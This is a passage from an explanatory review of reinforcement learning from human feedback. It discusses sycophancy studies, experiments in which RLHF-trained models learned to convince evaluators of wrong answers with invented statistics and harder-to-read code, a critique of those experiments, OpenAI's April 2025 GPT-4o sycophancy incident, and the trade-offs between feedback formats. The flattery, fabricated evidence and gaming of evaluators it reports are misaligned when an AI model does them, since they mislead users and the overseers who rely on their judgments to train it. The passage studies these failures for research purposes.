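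To see whether human feedback encourages this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They used these features to predict which reply the human evaluator had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and evaluators also favoured truthful replies.

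Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to choose between a reply that explained why a user's belief was wrong and a reply that persuasively agreed with it. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so they probably erred because the replies were persuasive, not because they enjoyed being agreed with.

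Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues therefore used a language model to judge whether a user's claim was valid and how far each reply endorsed it. They compared Anthropic's data with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between replies from different models, and with Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments from people in five countries.

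| Dataset | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Preferred reply was less agreeable | Difference in points | Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, the replies were equally agreeable. Excluding those ties, people chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data and 52% in Community Alignment. This preference was weak, and it often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation of sycophancy, that models learn to flatter because evaluators generally prefer agreement.

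The votes from Chatbot Arena fit that conclusion poorly, because the largest difference in their main breakdown was for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. But that figure may rest on little more than 100 comparisons, and if so, it could easily be ten points too high or too low.

A weak preference can also have a large effect after training. Suppose agreeing with the user raises a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, the most that Sharma and colleagues' analysis would allow. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement then adds 0.24 to the reward. If it adds the same amount to every reply, and developers apply the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, the policy with the best total score satisfies:

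odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × exp(g/β)

Here g is the extra reward for agreement and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model agreed half the time before training and β is 0.1, the odds of agreement rise elevenfold and the model agrees 92% of the time. With β at 0.5, it agrees 62% of the time. Real training may stop well short of these figures, and a good reward model would learn to reward agreement only when the user is right. But if most claims in the data are valid, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model could learn to associate agreement in general with reward, even if the evaluators judged every case correctly.

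Sycophancy also has sources other than human feedback. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models. When they trained a small model with AI judges, rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy produced about three points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played them down.

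### People judging a model before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes more convincing to real people. Their analysis uses three rewards. The oracle reward records whether an output is correct, the human reward records whether a person with limited time accepts it, and the training reward is an automatic substitute for the human reward. They expected a model trained on the substitute to win more approval from people without becoming more accurate.

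In one task, Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it on this task with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs.

There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers simulated one. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

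The researchers then recruited 35 people on Upwork to judge the answers and 10 university students to judge the programs. The Upwork evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. The students could run the code and had ten minutes for each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
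|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The researchers calculated false positive rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that they were comparing the same set of problems.

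The false positive rates in the first row are those of the opening example, but approval rose by only half as much. If about half of the answers were correct both times, the published figures imply that evaluators also approved roughly ten points fewer of the correct ones. Training had made the model's arguments more misleading about both correct and incorrect answers, and the 58.5% error rate is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

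After training, the model made up more convincing evidence. In one answer about open-access journals, it supported the wrong choice with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The model's incorrect programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but was clear enough for an evaluator to find the error.

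Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of them, depending on the case, so a few gullible people don't account for the result.

In an experiment reported in an appendix, the researchers trained the models on the oracle reward instead. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased far less than it had with the faulty reward. This suggests that the faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the models to produce convincing mistakes.

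### Whether the training was realistic

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disputed Wen and colleagues' description of their procedure as ordinary RLHF. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could not check an answer and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model in training was given a passage cut to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to assess these shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

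Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended on other details of the setup, even when most of the passage was missing.

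Wen and colleagues told the critics that the missing information was intentional, because real evaluators often can't check a long source. That limit is reasonable to simulate, and three minutes is too short to read these passages, which take about 15 minutes. But their paper did not mention the missing information, and a company would normally let its model read the document it answers questions about.

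The critique doesn't refute all of the evidence. Human evaluators did approve more wrong answers after the model was trained. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they can't say whether the 28% of answers that their own model still got wrong had become more convincing. They also didn't run a corrected version of the programming experiment. In the original, cuts affected roughly a third of the prompts, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

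The two studies suggest that a model learns to persuade when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the model is unlikely to be right. They don't show how often that happens in commercial training. The question-answering experiment used human feedback but withheld the passage from the reward model, and the programming experiment used no human feedback in training. Both used small, old models, and nobody appears to have repeated the human study on a newer one.

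### GPT-4o in April 2025

A well-documented commercial case involved ratings from ordinary users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

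The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

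This account suggests that the ratings were a likely contributor but not the only cause. OpenAI has not published a comparison of versions trained with and without them. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs ratings as a routine part of shaping the model. The later post is more specific and describes an additional signal, but neither post gives the signal's weight.

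OpenAI missed the problem in testing partly because none of the evaluations it required before release measured sycophancy. The new version also did well on general tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

The trial with users was a particularly weak safeguard because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had added thumbs ratings to the training reward. If training teaches a model to exploit a weakness in users' ratings, a trial that counts those ratings will record the result as an improvement. In the opening example, such a trial would favour the chatbot with 82.5% approval over the one with 70.5%. The expert testers were judging the model's behaviour against OpenAI's written principles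 as well as their own taste, so they could notice something that did not show up in users' ratings.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. OpenAI made these commitments in the weeks around the incident, and they don't show how well the changes worked.

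The case is stronger evidence about users than about paid evaluators. Chandna and colleagues likewise accept that optimising for user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiments reveal much about standard training on paid evaluators' judgments. A user who asks for praise of a business plan has a personal stake in the answer that a contractor usually lacks. The high figure for Chatbot Arena in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study is consistent with this difference, although its prompts and models also differed from those in the other datasets.

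### Remedies for known and unknown cues

Once developers know that a cue such as length sways evaluators, they can reduce the reward for it, but good answers often have that cue too. If users' stated beliefs are right 80% of the time, a flat penalty for agreement discourages four good replies for every bad one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead suggest checking and reweighting the data so that a preference for agreement is not concentrated in cases where the user needs correcting.

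Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler fix. Before the reward model scored a reply, they added an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. They then had the reward model choose the best of up to 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. The added request made the chosen replies somewhat more truthful, but still much less so than those chosen by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies chosen by the reward model without the request were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge.

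If one person wrote the prompt and another judged the reply, the evaluator would have no stake in being agreed with. This would do little to stop evaluators from favoring persuasive mistakes, since crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study sometimes preferred the sycophantic reply even when the misconception was a stranger's. A direct test would have the person who wrote the prompt and a stranger judge the same pair of replies, but none of these studies did this.

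Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained evaluators who have an incentive to be accurate. Wen and colleagues used such evaluators. They dismissed people who blindly agreed with the model during a training phase, and paid $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one. Their evaluators still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, though they might have done better with more time.

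Collecting feedback later helps when users have by then found out that an answer was bad. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers, for example, gave better feedback after seeing the result of their purchase. But if a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief about history, the user may never find out and could stay satisfied for years. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction would not catch that error.

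Fact-checking is probably the best protection against misleading cues that nobody has identified. A reliable check will reject a wrong answer whether its appeal comes from confidence, invented statistics or something no researcher has named. Wen and colleagues' results support this, since training on the oracle reward largely avoided the rise in false positives without anyone listing the tricks to avoid. But the protection depends on how reliable the check is. Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong answers after searching online, and critiques or debates can also mislead evaluators. Fact-checking also can't settle questions of tone, such as whether a condolence letter is sincere or cloying.

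Wen and colleagues adapted a detector that searches inside a model for signs of deception. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model's wrong programs.

Developers can still look for the effect of a cue without knowing what it is. They could collect the model's outputs on problems with known answers, before and after training, and have evaluators judge them without seeing the answers. They could then compare how often the evaluators judged wrong outputs to be correct. About 65 wrong outputs from each version would usually be enough to detect a rise from 41% to 65%, but detecting a rise to 46% would take about 1,500 from each. The evaluators should be people whose judgments did not train the model, like the second group OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

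Casper and colleagues classify the problem as fundamental. That seems right for work nobody can check, but Chandna and colleagues' result shows how much depends on what the reward model and the policy have access to. Developers can compare false positive rates only on problems with known answers. For personal advice or poetry, they have no similar way to tell whether a rise in approval after training means the replies have improved or have only become more pleasing.

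## Comparisons, ratings, corrections and written comments

An evaluator who approves a convincing but wrong answer often records the judgment with a single click. The click doesn't show which sentences they checked or how much a mistake would matter. A more detailed form could capture some of this, but it would take longer to fill in, and the developer would need a way to turn the answers into a reward. Casper and colleagues class this trade-off between richness and efficiency as fundamental.

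### Eight forms of answer

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a model asked to name the three most common gases in the atmosphere. The model's answer opens with an unnecessary remark about gravity, correctly names nitrogen and oxygen, and then gives carbon dioxide as the third gas instead of argon. An evaluator could judge this answer in at least eight ways.

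| Form | What the evaluator does | What enters the reward model | What it leaves out | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Chooses between this answer and another | Which answer won | How much better it was, and why | Reading two answers |
| Ranking | Puts four answers in order | Six pairs, each with a winner | The size of each gap, and the reasons | Reading four answers |
| Rating | Gives the answer 5 out of 10 | The number, as a target to predict | The reasons, and small differences between answers with equal scores | Reading one answer and deciding what a 5 means |
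| Category label | Marks it "incorrect" | The category | Anything the categories don't cover | Often low |
| Correction | Changes "carbon dioxide" to "argon" | The corrected answer as the winner over the original | How serious the mistake was | High, and it takes knowledge of the right answer |
| Marked passages | Marks the remark about gravity as irrelevant and the last sentence as false | A label for each sentence or part of a sentence | How one fault weighs against another | Close reading of one answer |
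| Written comment | Writes "The third gas is argon, and gravity is beside the point" | Whatever a model extracts from the comment | Anything the model misreads | Reading and writing |
| Rubric | Lists the three gases that a good answer must name | The number of criteria the answer meets | Any quality missing from the list | High for each question, low for each further answer |

Some of these forms overlap. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, says that developers can turn a correction into a comparison or train the policy on it directly. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that developers generally combine corrections with other kinds of feedback. A ranking of four answers amounts to six comparisons, but they aren't independent, because an evaluator who misreads one answer can get three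 of the six wrong.

### How a majority can hide a large benefit

Casper and colleagues give an example of what comparisons leave out. Evaluators always value option A at 1. They value option B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook its merits. Option B might be a reply that warns about a dangerous drug interaction in a paragraph most evaluators skim, while option A is a slightly tidier reply without the warning.

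If evaluators only choose between A and B, they choose A 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's, and reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards A. But B's average recorded value is 0.4 × 10 = 4, compared with 1 for A. If B's merits are present even when evaluators overlook them, its true value is always 10.

Comparisons favour B only if evaluators notice its merits more than half the time, but the average favours B if they notice them more than 10% of the time. Between 10% and 50%, comparisons and averages give opposite results. Casper and colleagues describe the general effect as training policies for high median performance instead of high average performance.

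Ratings would reverse the result because developers usually fit them by minimising the squared error, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean. The reward model would therefore learn 4 for B and 1 for A. Asking how strongly evaluators prefer the winner can also reverse the result, depending on how training uses the answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a study from NVIDIA, compare two formulas for the penalty on each comparison:

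required margin: −log σ(d − m)

weighted comparison: −m × log σ(d)

Here d is the winner's reward minus the loser's, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and m is the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". In the example, m would be 1 for A's wins and 3 for B's.

| What training uses | Result |
|---|---|
| The choice alone | A leads by 0.41 |
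| Strength as a required margin | A leads by about 0.40 |
| Strength as a weight | B leads by 0.69 |
| Ratings on the original scale | B leads by 3 |

The required margin doesn't help B here because it limits how much any one vote can affect the rewards, so 40 strong votes can't outweigh 60 weak ones. A weight of 3 makes each strong vote count three times. Collecting preference strength is therefore useful only if the training formula can use it.

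Ratings can lose the same information if the scale is too short. On a five-point form, evaluators might give A a 3 for being acceptable, and give B a 5 when they notice the warning and a 1 when they don't. B's mean would be 2.6, so A would again rank higher. Casper and colleagues cite work by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky showing that a ranking learned from such scales can be the opposite of the true one.

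### What comparisons alone cannot identify

Training also involves trading improvements on one request against losses on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method using only comparisons between replies to the same request can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

The proof uses two models and two requests. Suppose model 1 gives safer medical advice and model 2 writes a more elegant email. Two developers agree on which reply is better in each case, but one cares far more about the medical advice and the other about the email. Their comparisons would be identical no matter how many of this kind they made, so a training method would have to select the same model for both developers, and one would get the wrong model.

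Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people choose a reply is a poor measure of how strongly they prefer it. People usually defend comparisons by saying that the Bradley–Terry model can infer strength of preference from this frequency. But in Whitfill and Slocum's example, nearly everyone would choose a reply without an obvious spelling mistake over the same reply with one, and nearly everyone would choose accurate health information over dangerous misinformation, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also have only one comparison for each pair, which is too few to show how often people would make the same choice.

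Comparisons can still be useful despite the theorem, which concerns a method that must work for every possible developer and every set of available models, with no other information. A developer can supply the missing priorities in other ways, such as by giving medical requests more weight in training, but someone still has to decide how much weight to add.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking evaluators how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace one reply with the other. A reward fitted to the answers identifies the best model if the answers are accurate and cover every case, and if each extra dollar is worth the same to the evaluator. In the study, five evaluators gave hypothetical prices for improvements in more than 25,000 pairs of replies. The researchers divided each person's prices by the standard deviation of those prices to put them on a common scale. One large improvement,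 priced at 6.34, replaced the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with an explanation of data structures. A small one, priced at 0.13, replaced an adequate definition of "nuclear family" with a more formal one.

The most direct test used pairs of simple models that differed on only three requests, so evaluators could judge each model as a whole. The evaluators first compared and priced the replies, then said which model they preferred. A version of DPO trained on the prices chose the preferred model in 90% of 401 tests, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 tests. Evaluators who had just priced three improvements may also have added up the prices when choosing a model, which would favour the new method.

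The gains were smaller when Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real prices. The model produced the preferred reply about as often with either method (51.6% and 51.1%). When they weighted each case by its price, the new method scored 56.7% and the other 52.8%, so the new method did better where evaluators thought the choice mattered more. It did worse on style. On Arena-Hard, its win rate was 5.9%, compared with 3.8% for the other method. Whitfill and Slocum describe this as almost 55% more wins, but both models lost nearly every contest.

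A simulation gave much larger gains, with average reward about 50% higher than under ordinary DPO. However, a reward model supplied exact differences in quality, and human evaluators can't be so precise. The simulation shows how much information about the strength of preferences could help, but it didn't test how much of that information people can provide.

### When ratings and comparisons conflict

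If evaluators had a fixed opinion of each reply, rating two replies separately and comparing them directly should produce the same winner. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences*, using 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. One group of 13 Mechanical Turk workers rated single replies from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the replies in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers combined three people's judgments for each item.

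The two formats gave different results on 59% of pairs. On 45% of pairs, only one format gave a tie, and on 14%, the formats gave opposite winners.

Different people used each format, so ordinary disagreement could explain much of the 59% figure. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's comparison matched the combined judgment of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. The published figures for ratings against comparisons give 63.1% when scored the same way. Switching formats produced about as much disagreement as asking one more person the same question, although this isn't a perfect control because two panels of three should agree more often than one person and a panel.

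The replies in conflicting pairs were also closer in quality on average. But in some cases the format seemed to change what people looked for. In one example, people comparing two replies preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while people rating them marked the dense one down because it was hard to read and departed from the instructions.

HelpSteer2-Preference provides a closer test of one person's consistency, because its evaluators rated both replies and then compared them in the same sitting. The difference between the two helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. People who have just rated two replies will probably try to choose consistently, so this may overstate how well the formats would match on separate days. Even so, evaluators showed a consistent preference for one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings,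 which means the five-point scale had hidden differences they could see.

### How the test format affects the winner

Bansal and colleagues next trained separate reward models on ratings and on comparisons made by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies from Alpaca. People then judged the chosen replies against those of an older OpenAI model, again using both ratings and comparisons.

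| Human test | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are increases in win rate over an Alpaca reply picked at random. Training on comparisons produced more than twice the gain of training on ratings when people compared replies, but this advantage disappeared when they rated them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each test format favours models trained on the same format. The first row supports this much better than the second, where a gap of 0.7 points across 553 requests could easily be due to chance.

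A developer who uses comparisons for both training and testing may therefore overestimate the benefit of collecting them. But HelpSteer2-Preference found an exception when it tested reward models on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better of two replies. Models trained on ratings did slightly better than models trained on comparisons, even though this format should favour comparisons.

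| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Which reply won | 91.5 |
| Which reply won, with strength as a required margin | 91.5 |
| Which reply won, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

These differences are small, and gaps of about a point could be partly due to chance. Using both formats gave the best result, which is plausible because people make different mistakes when rating than when comparing. Evaluators only had to read the replies once to give both, so the second answer probably took much less time than the first.

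### Calibration and order effects

Ratings are hard to combine because people use the numbers differently. Suppose a strict evaluator gives good replies a 2 and bad ones a 1, while a generous evaluator gives them a 5 and a 4. If the strict evaluator rates the good reply and the generous one rates the bad reply, the bad reply gets the higher rating, 4 to 2. A comparison avoids this problem because the same person judges both replies.

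Developers can subtract each evaluator's average rating and divide by the spread of their ratings. This works if everyone has judged a similar mix of replies. If one person received mostly excellent replies, the correction would wrongly lower their ratings as though that person had been generous. It also can't separate replies that all received the top score. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people gave a large share of replies a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did so less than 5% of the time.

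An evaluator's rating scale can shift during a session. A mediocre reply may earn a 5 after several terrible ones and a 3 after several good ones. Casper and colleagues describe ratings as more vulnerable than comparisons to order effects and to inconsistency between evaluators. They also say ratings take more mental effort, because people often have no clear way to put a number on success.

The order of the replies can also affect comparisons. The HelpSteer2 evaluators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the more recent reply may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second replies. Randomising the order would separate these explanations and stop a preference for the second position from favouring any particular model.

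### When the right label is not on offer

A category label takes little effort, but it can mislead if none of the categories fits. The answer about gases is two-thirds right. If a form offers only "correct" and "incorrect", one evaluator will choose "incorrect" because of the carbon dioxide, and another will choose "correct" because most of the answer is true. Their labels will look like a disagreement about chemistry, although they agree on every fact.

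Casper and colleagues use the term "choice set misspecification" for cases where the learner treats each label as the best of the listed options, but the evaluator may have had another option in mind. More labels won't correct the error, because every evaluator faces the same incomplete list. A thumbs-down button is an extreme case, since a user may press it because the reply was false, slow, rude or unwelcome.

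An extra option can help, but developers have to decide how to use the judgments it collects. HelpSteer2's evaluators could mark "Neither response is valid" when both replies were too bad to compare, and the researchers excluded those judgments. This prevents the reward model from treating the less terrible reply as good, but also keeps it from learning that both replies failed. The researchers didn't offer a tie option because they wanted evaluators to look harder for differences. The researchers then removed 22% of the samples because the combined preference was zero.

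They also removed the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement and kept the three most similar judgments for each remaining task. Agreement rose from a weighted kappa of 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Much of that increase is automatic, because discarding the judgments that differ most raises agreement even if those judgments were right.

### Corrections and marked passages

A correction gives the model a better answer, which a comparison between two flawed replies cannot do. But to correct an answer about the most abundant gases in dry air, an evaluator has to know that the third is argon. A less knowledgeable evaluator might still recognise that another answer is better. Casper and colleagues therefore describe corrections as demanding and dependent on the evaluator's skill. The reward model may also learn to recognise the evaluator's writing style, because the corrected version is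 always preferred to the original.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues compared corrections with five other forms of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, descriptions of which situations are good or bad, and comparisons between such descriptions. They used ten simulated tasks, mostly robot movement and driving. Other forms matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks, and descriptions were generally the best. Descriptions were also less affected when the researchers added errors. Combining all six forms did as well as the best single form on one task, but no better than average on another.

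Metz and colleagues generated all of this feedback by computer from the tasks' true rewards or from expert agents. Each form received 10,000 examples, so the experiment didn't account for the extra work a person needs to make a correction rather than a click. The simulated corrections were also always improvements. The results show that comparisons have no inherent advantage for learning a reward, but they don't show which form would be best for a given number of hours of human work. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions, which did best, would be difficult to collect from people.

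Wu and colleagues had workers read short answers to factual questions, along with the passages that the answers should draw on. The workers recorded three types of fault: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable statements; and missing information. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each type. Two workers seldom marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences had a false statement, so the reward model for factual errors scored one sentence at a time.

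This lets training reward the good parts of an answer and penalise the bad ones. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with an answer on whether water boils faster at high altitude. The first sentence wrongly says that water takes longer to boil there, and gets −0.5 for accuracy. The second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there, and gets +0.5. Both sentences get +0.3 for relevance, and the whole answer gets +0.3 for completeness. An ordinary reward model gives the answer a single score of −0.35, which doesn't show which sentence was at fault.

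The separate rewards in this illustration add up to +0.9, even though the first sentence answers the question incorrectly. The total depends on the weights the developer chooses for relevance, accuracy and completeness. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average length of answers rose from 102 to 179, and the model copied a lot of text from the passages. Without the accuracy reward, the model answered more directly but made more things up. Marking faults therefore shows the developer where they are, but it doesn't answer Whitfill and Slocum's question of how much each one matters.

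The reward models for marked passages identified irrelevant text with 70% accuracy and factual errors with 78%. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 71% of the time, while an ordinary reward model predicted workers' overall preferences only 57% of the time. Workers also agreed more often about specific faults than about which answer was better overall. Narrow questions seem easier for both people and models, at least when the answers are factual.

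### Written comments

In a written comment, an evaluator can explain a fault that the feedback form doesn't cover, such as a joke that would be fine at a party but cruel at a funeral. The developer then has to work out what the evaluator meant and how broadly the comment applies. "Too long" might be a complaint about this reply or about long replies in general. Casper and colleagues say that vague wording and cultural differences in language make it harder to learn a reward from comments. In 2023 they said that researchers had not yet applied existing techniques for this kind of learning to large language models.

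HelpSteer2-Preference tested this a year later. Its evaluators explained each preference in writing, and Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a similar explanation before naming the better reply. The model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, slightly below the 90.0 that the same kind of model scored when trained to name the better reply without an explanation.

This is evidence against one use of comments, training a model to imitate them. An evaluator may choose a reply for several reasons and write down only the easiest to express. When a model is trained to reproduce that explanation, much of what it learns is wording that doesn't affect the verdict. The experiment used a 2024 model, and newer models that reason better might learn more from the same explanations.

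Comments may be more useful for improving a reply than for scoring it. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written feedback and edits from people and used them to train one model to comment on a draft and another to revise it. A third model writes the draft. Performance on Arena-Hard improved when the system produced more drafts, comments and revisions. This shows that the system can benefit from extra computation on open-ended requests, but not how much worse it would be if the comments used in training came from an AI model instead of people.

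The procedure also does not need a reward model to interpret the human comments. Casper and colleagues' definition of RLHF excludes methods that train a policy on written feedback without a reward model, so success with such methods would not show that RLHF had overcome the trade-off.

### Rubrics written by experts

An expert who writes a rubric makes some of the judgments before seeing the answers. For the question about gases, a rubric could give one point each for nitrogen, oxygen and argon, and the model's answer would score 2 out of 3. A language model can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers, which saves the expert a lot of work if training uses the same question many times. A reward model trained on comparisons can also score any number of answers and, unlike this rubric, can score answers to new questions.

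The main weakness of rubrics, like that of category labels, is that they miss faults they don't list. An answer that named the right gases but invented their percentages would still score 3 out of 3. Training can make this problem worse, because the policy gets no reward for avoiding unlisted faults. Experts could add a general criterion such as "contains no false statements", but the model applying the rubric would then have to find the errors with little help from the experts.

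Recent evidence supports writing rubrics for particular tasks, since query-specific rubrics predicted readers' preferences between research reports better than general ones did. But experts can still disagree when the criteria are specific, as they did in PRBench. These studies measured agreement and prediction, so they don't show that an hour spent on a rubric improves a trained model more than an hour spent on comparisons.

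### Whether the trade-off is fixed

Richer answers can take little extra effort. Whitfill and Slocum's evaluators reported that adding a price made each comparison take roughly 6% to 10% longer. If that is accurate, a budget that would pay for 1,000 plain comparisons would pay for at least 900 with prices. The estimate is anecdotal, but most of the work is reading the replies, which evaluators have to do in either case.

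In Wu and colleagues' experiment, workers took about six minutes to mark the faults in one answer, about as long as they took to compare four answers to a question in every possible pair. The marking time included writing a corrected version, so marking alone may be faster. The researchers who created the original question set reported that writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

Because the two formats took the same time, this experiment is a fairly good test of the value of richer feedback. Wu and colleagues trained one model on each kind of feedback, using the same number of questions, and asked workers to compare the models' answers to 200 new questions. They judged the answers from the model trained on marked passages more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. That model also made fewer factual errors. On overall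 quality, workers preferred it in 30.5% of cases and the other model in 24.5%, a difference of only 12 questions, which could be chance.

Richer feedback reduced the specific faults that workers had marked, without taking more of their time, and perhaps improved the answers slightly overall. The models were tiny by current standards and the answers were short. Marking faults might have a larger advantage with longer answers, because a single verdict on a ten-page report leaves out so much. Comparisons might work better for short poems, since a reader can prefer one poem without being able to point to a faulty line in the other.

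Language models have made rich feedback easier to use, though not necessarily easier to give. A model could turn the comment about argon into four kinds of training data: a marked sentence, a corrected answer, a rubric criterion and several comparisons. But all four would depend on a single human judgment and the model's interpretation of it, so a mistake in either would appear in all of them. Checking the interpretation with the evaluator would catch some of these errors but use up some of the time saved.

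## Choosing examples and spending a limited budget

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose who will judge replies and which ones they will judge. Specialists cost more, so hiring them means fewer labels. Asking three people to judge the same pair of replies leaves two other pairs unjudged, and judging the end of a long conversation takes as much time as judging several short ones.

### What evaluators are paid

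Most recent pay figures come from job adverts. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) report rates from Mercor and similar companies, which recruit evaluators for AI laboratories. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) covers Scale AI's platform Outlier. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives industry-wide averages that Mercor compiled from job sites.

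| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tagalog work in the Philippines | Up to $7.50 | Infobae |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Dagens PS |
| Generalist at Mercor | $50 | CBS News |
| Average job at Mercor | $105 | CBS News |
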